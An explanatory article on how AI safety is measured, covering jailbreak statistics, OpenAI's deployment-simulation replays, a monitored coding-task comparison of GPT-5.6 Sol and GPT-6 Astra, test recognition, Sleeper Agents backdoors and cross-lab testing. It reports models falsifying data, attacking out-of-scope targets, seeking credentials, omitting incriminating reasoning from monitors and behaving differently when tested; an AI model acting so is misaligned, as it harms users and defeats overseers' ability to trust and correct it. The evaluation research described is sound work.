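The overall failure rate falls by only 5%, which is the reduction on jailbreaks (80%) multiplied by their share of the old model's failures (6.7%). If the failure rate on ordinary requests rose even slightly, from 0.05% to 0.055%, the new model would fail 754 times, more often than the old one.

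The overall rate counts every failure equally, though. If the successful jailbreaks give people help with weapons and the other failures are mostly rude remarks, preventing 40 jailbreaks could matter more than preventing all the rest.

The mix of requests can also change in response to the model. If every attacker in the example kept trying until an attempt worked, there would still be 50 successful jailbreaks, but they would take about 500 attempts instead of 100.

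### Sensitive conversations in tests and in real traffic

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the estimated change in real traffic, the results of automated tests on hard conversations, and ratings by mental health clinicians. The table shows the reduction in undesired responses.

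| Topic | Real traffic | Hard automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The hard tests showed a larger improvement than real traffic on two topics and a slightly smaller one on self-harm, so no fixed rule converts one into the other. Two of the gains may look so large because the tests, like OpenAI's other hard tests, were built from cases the earlier model handled badly. The clinicians' figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

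The traffic figures have weaknesses too. OpenAI's 65% reduction for self-harm includes the effect of other safeguards it introduced alongside the new model. The relevant conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of them.

Even if the old model had failed on all of those messages, a 65% reduction would lower the failure rate across all messages by only 0.0065 percentage points. The improvement still matters a great deal because, each week, about 1,500 of every million users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

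Some results got worse after the update. OpenAI reported that the model did slightly worse on difficult prompts about extremism and that its hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer can estimate a new model's failure rate in ordinary use before releasing it. OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and remove information that identifies the users.
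2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response.
3. Grade the responses for known types of failure, and search them for new ones.
4. After release, make the same measurements on real traffic to see how accurate the estimates were.

OpenAI used an experimental version of this method for GPT-5.5 and a revised one for GPT-5.6. On hard prompts, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six of nine categories. The failure rate rose from 1.3% to 4.1% on self-harm and from 0% to 7.5% on extremism. OpenAI said most of the declines were not statistically significant. It also found that the lower score on hate came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policy allows such translation.

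OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average. The predicted rate changed significantly in only two categories. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, while disallowed responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the overall risk, though it would mean about 20 more violations in every 100,000 turns. The company used a lenient threshold for significance and did not adjust it for the number of categories, so one of the changes could easily be due to chance. A different category, gore, had stood out in the tests on hard prompts.

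These estimates can't be compared across system cards, because OpenAI substantially changed its method between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cards. When it simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment, even though the published estimate had fallen 85%, from 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How accurate the replays are

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested OpenAI's replay method on 20 types of failure, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases, and compared its predictions with those from OpenAI's hard prompts. In 13 cases, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases and the hard prompts in 7, about as often as a coin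 toss would. Thirteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a strong reason not to treat an improvement on hard prompts as an improvement in ordinary use.

The replays were less good at predicting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4, which was wrong by a factor of 21, was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted this behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but it occurred in 35.2.

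Overall, the replays predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates about as well as assuming they would match its predecessor's. The replays were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They are therefore most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the last one.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools responded, rather than to changes in what people asked. OpenAI can probably reduce those errors with better engineering.

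Replays have a clear advantage over comparing real traffic before and after a release, because both models respond to the same conversations, so changes in what users ask can't affect the comparison. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt.

Replaying old conversations through a new model can miss rare failures, which is its main weakness. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model, and an attacker can't adapt during a replay. Developers therefore still need to look for rare but severe failures with hard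 prompts and adaptive attackers.

### GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI also replayed coding tasks that its own employees had given to Codex. Another model simulated most of the tools' responses so that the tested models could not do real damage, such as deleting files or sending data. A monitor then rated the severity of each model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

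| Flags on the same 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) | 53% |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% |

Neither model received a severity-4 flag. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% for the reduction in severe flags. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. However, Astra received more flags than the earlier model for searching for passwords and other credentials.

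Astra benefits from being compared with Sol. In the same kind of simulation two months earlier, OpenAI had found that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed increases of similar size, which is good evidence that the simulation reflects real behaviour. Some of Astra's 53% reduction may therefore only reverse the increase from GPT-5.5 to Sol. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of Astra with GPT-5.5 on these tasks.

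The monitor could also miss a larger share of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's, because it relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a reduction of 30%. The gap in detection may be smaller than this, because many severe actions are obvious without the reasoning.

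OpenAI presents the result as a sign of the risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users, because outside users use the model differently. Under the weighting formula, if Astra improved mainly on tasks that are common at OpenAI and rare elsewhere, customers would see a smaller reduction than OpenAI did.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 99–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a question looked like part of an exam.

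A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. External tests of GPT-6 Astra, described in OpenAI's system card for the model, show both possibilities.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36% of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of more than 99%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

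In simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges run by AISI, the British government institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these results may overstate how often it would attack real targets. However, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

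Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence. One group changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Another found that models which mentioned a test often behaved more safely. But when Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of open models, the models' answers changed little, if at all. A model can also recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal distinguishing tests from real use in all six models it examined, but this does not show that the models' behaviour depends on the signal.

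A developer comparing two models has to check whether the new one recognises tests more often. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising the test on 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's on 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Test recognition visible in Astra's reasoning therefore doesn't explain its improvement, though unstated recognition might.

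The problem is probably smaller for jailbreak tests than for staged scenarios with agents. A real attacker can send the same words as a tester, so the model has little basis for telling them apart.

### Hidden behaviour that survives training

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless a prompt contained a particular cue, in which case the models wrote insecure code. Standard safety training, including adversarial training, did not reliably remove this behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the cue more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of eliminating it.

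A measured improvement could be misleading if a model still misbehaves on a cue that the test doesn't include. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it sees the exact cue, and also on 10% of test prompts that only resemble it. If training stops the model from misbehaving on the similar prompts, its measured failure rate falls from 10% to zero, but it still misbehaves whenever the exact cue appears.

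The experiment shows that passing tests after safety training doesn't prove a hidden behaviour has gone. The main counter-argument is that the researchers put the behaviour in the model themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't show that released models become deceptive on their own, or how common such behaviour is.

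Later work suggests that developers have some defences. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced similar planted behaviour by perturbing activations inside the model, without knowing the cue. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Such exercises let a developer measure how well its auditors find hidden behaviour, which an ordinary failure rate doesn't measure.

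### What outside testers add

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so the tests could run.

The exchange showed how much a model's apparent safety can depend on who tests it. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, o4-mini did better than the Claude models. But in Anthropic's tests, o4-mini was one of three OpenAI models more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic also tested situations that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing.

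Conclusions that OpenAI and Anthropic reached independently are more convincing than either company's results alone. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse.

Outside tests can have the same flaws as a developer's own. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automated grader. Another test used prompts from people who had attacked particular OpenAI models, which gave the Claude models an advantage.

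An outside tester can find a failure that the developer's own test missed, as AISI did with Astra. OpenAI had given its models extremely difficult cybersecurity tasks and planted a service nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautioned that this result did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary, and in AISI's different scenario Astra did go out of bounds in 12% of runs when the instructions left internet access open.

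Outsiders usually lack recent user conversations, which makes it hard for them to estimate failure rates in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat replays correctly identified the safer of two models 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.
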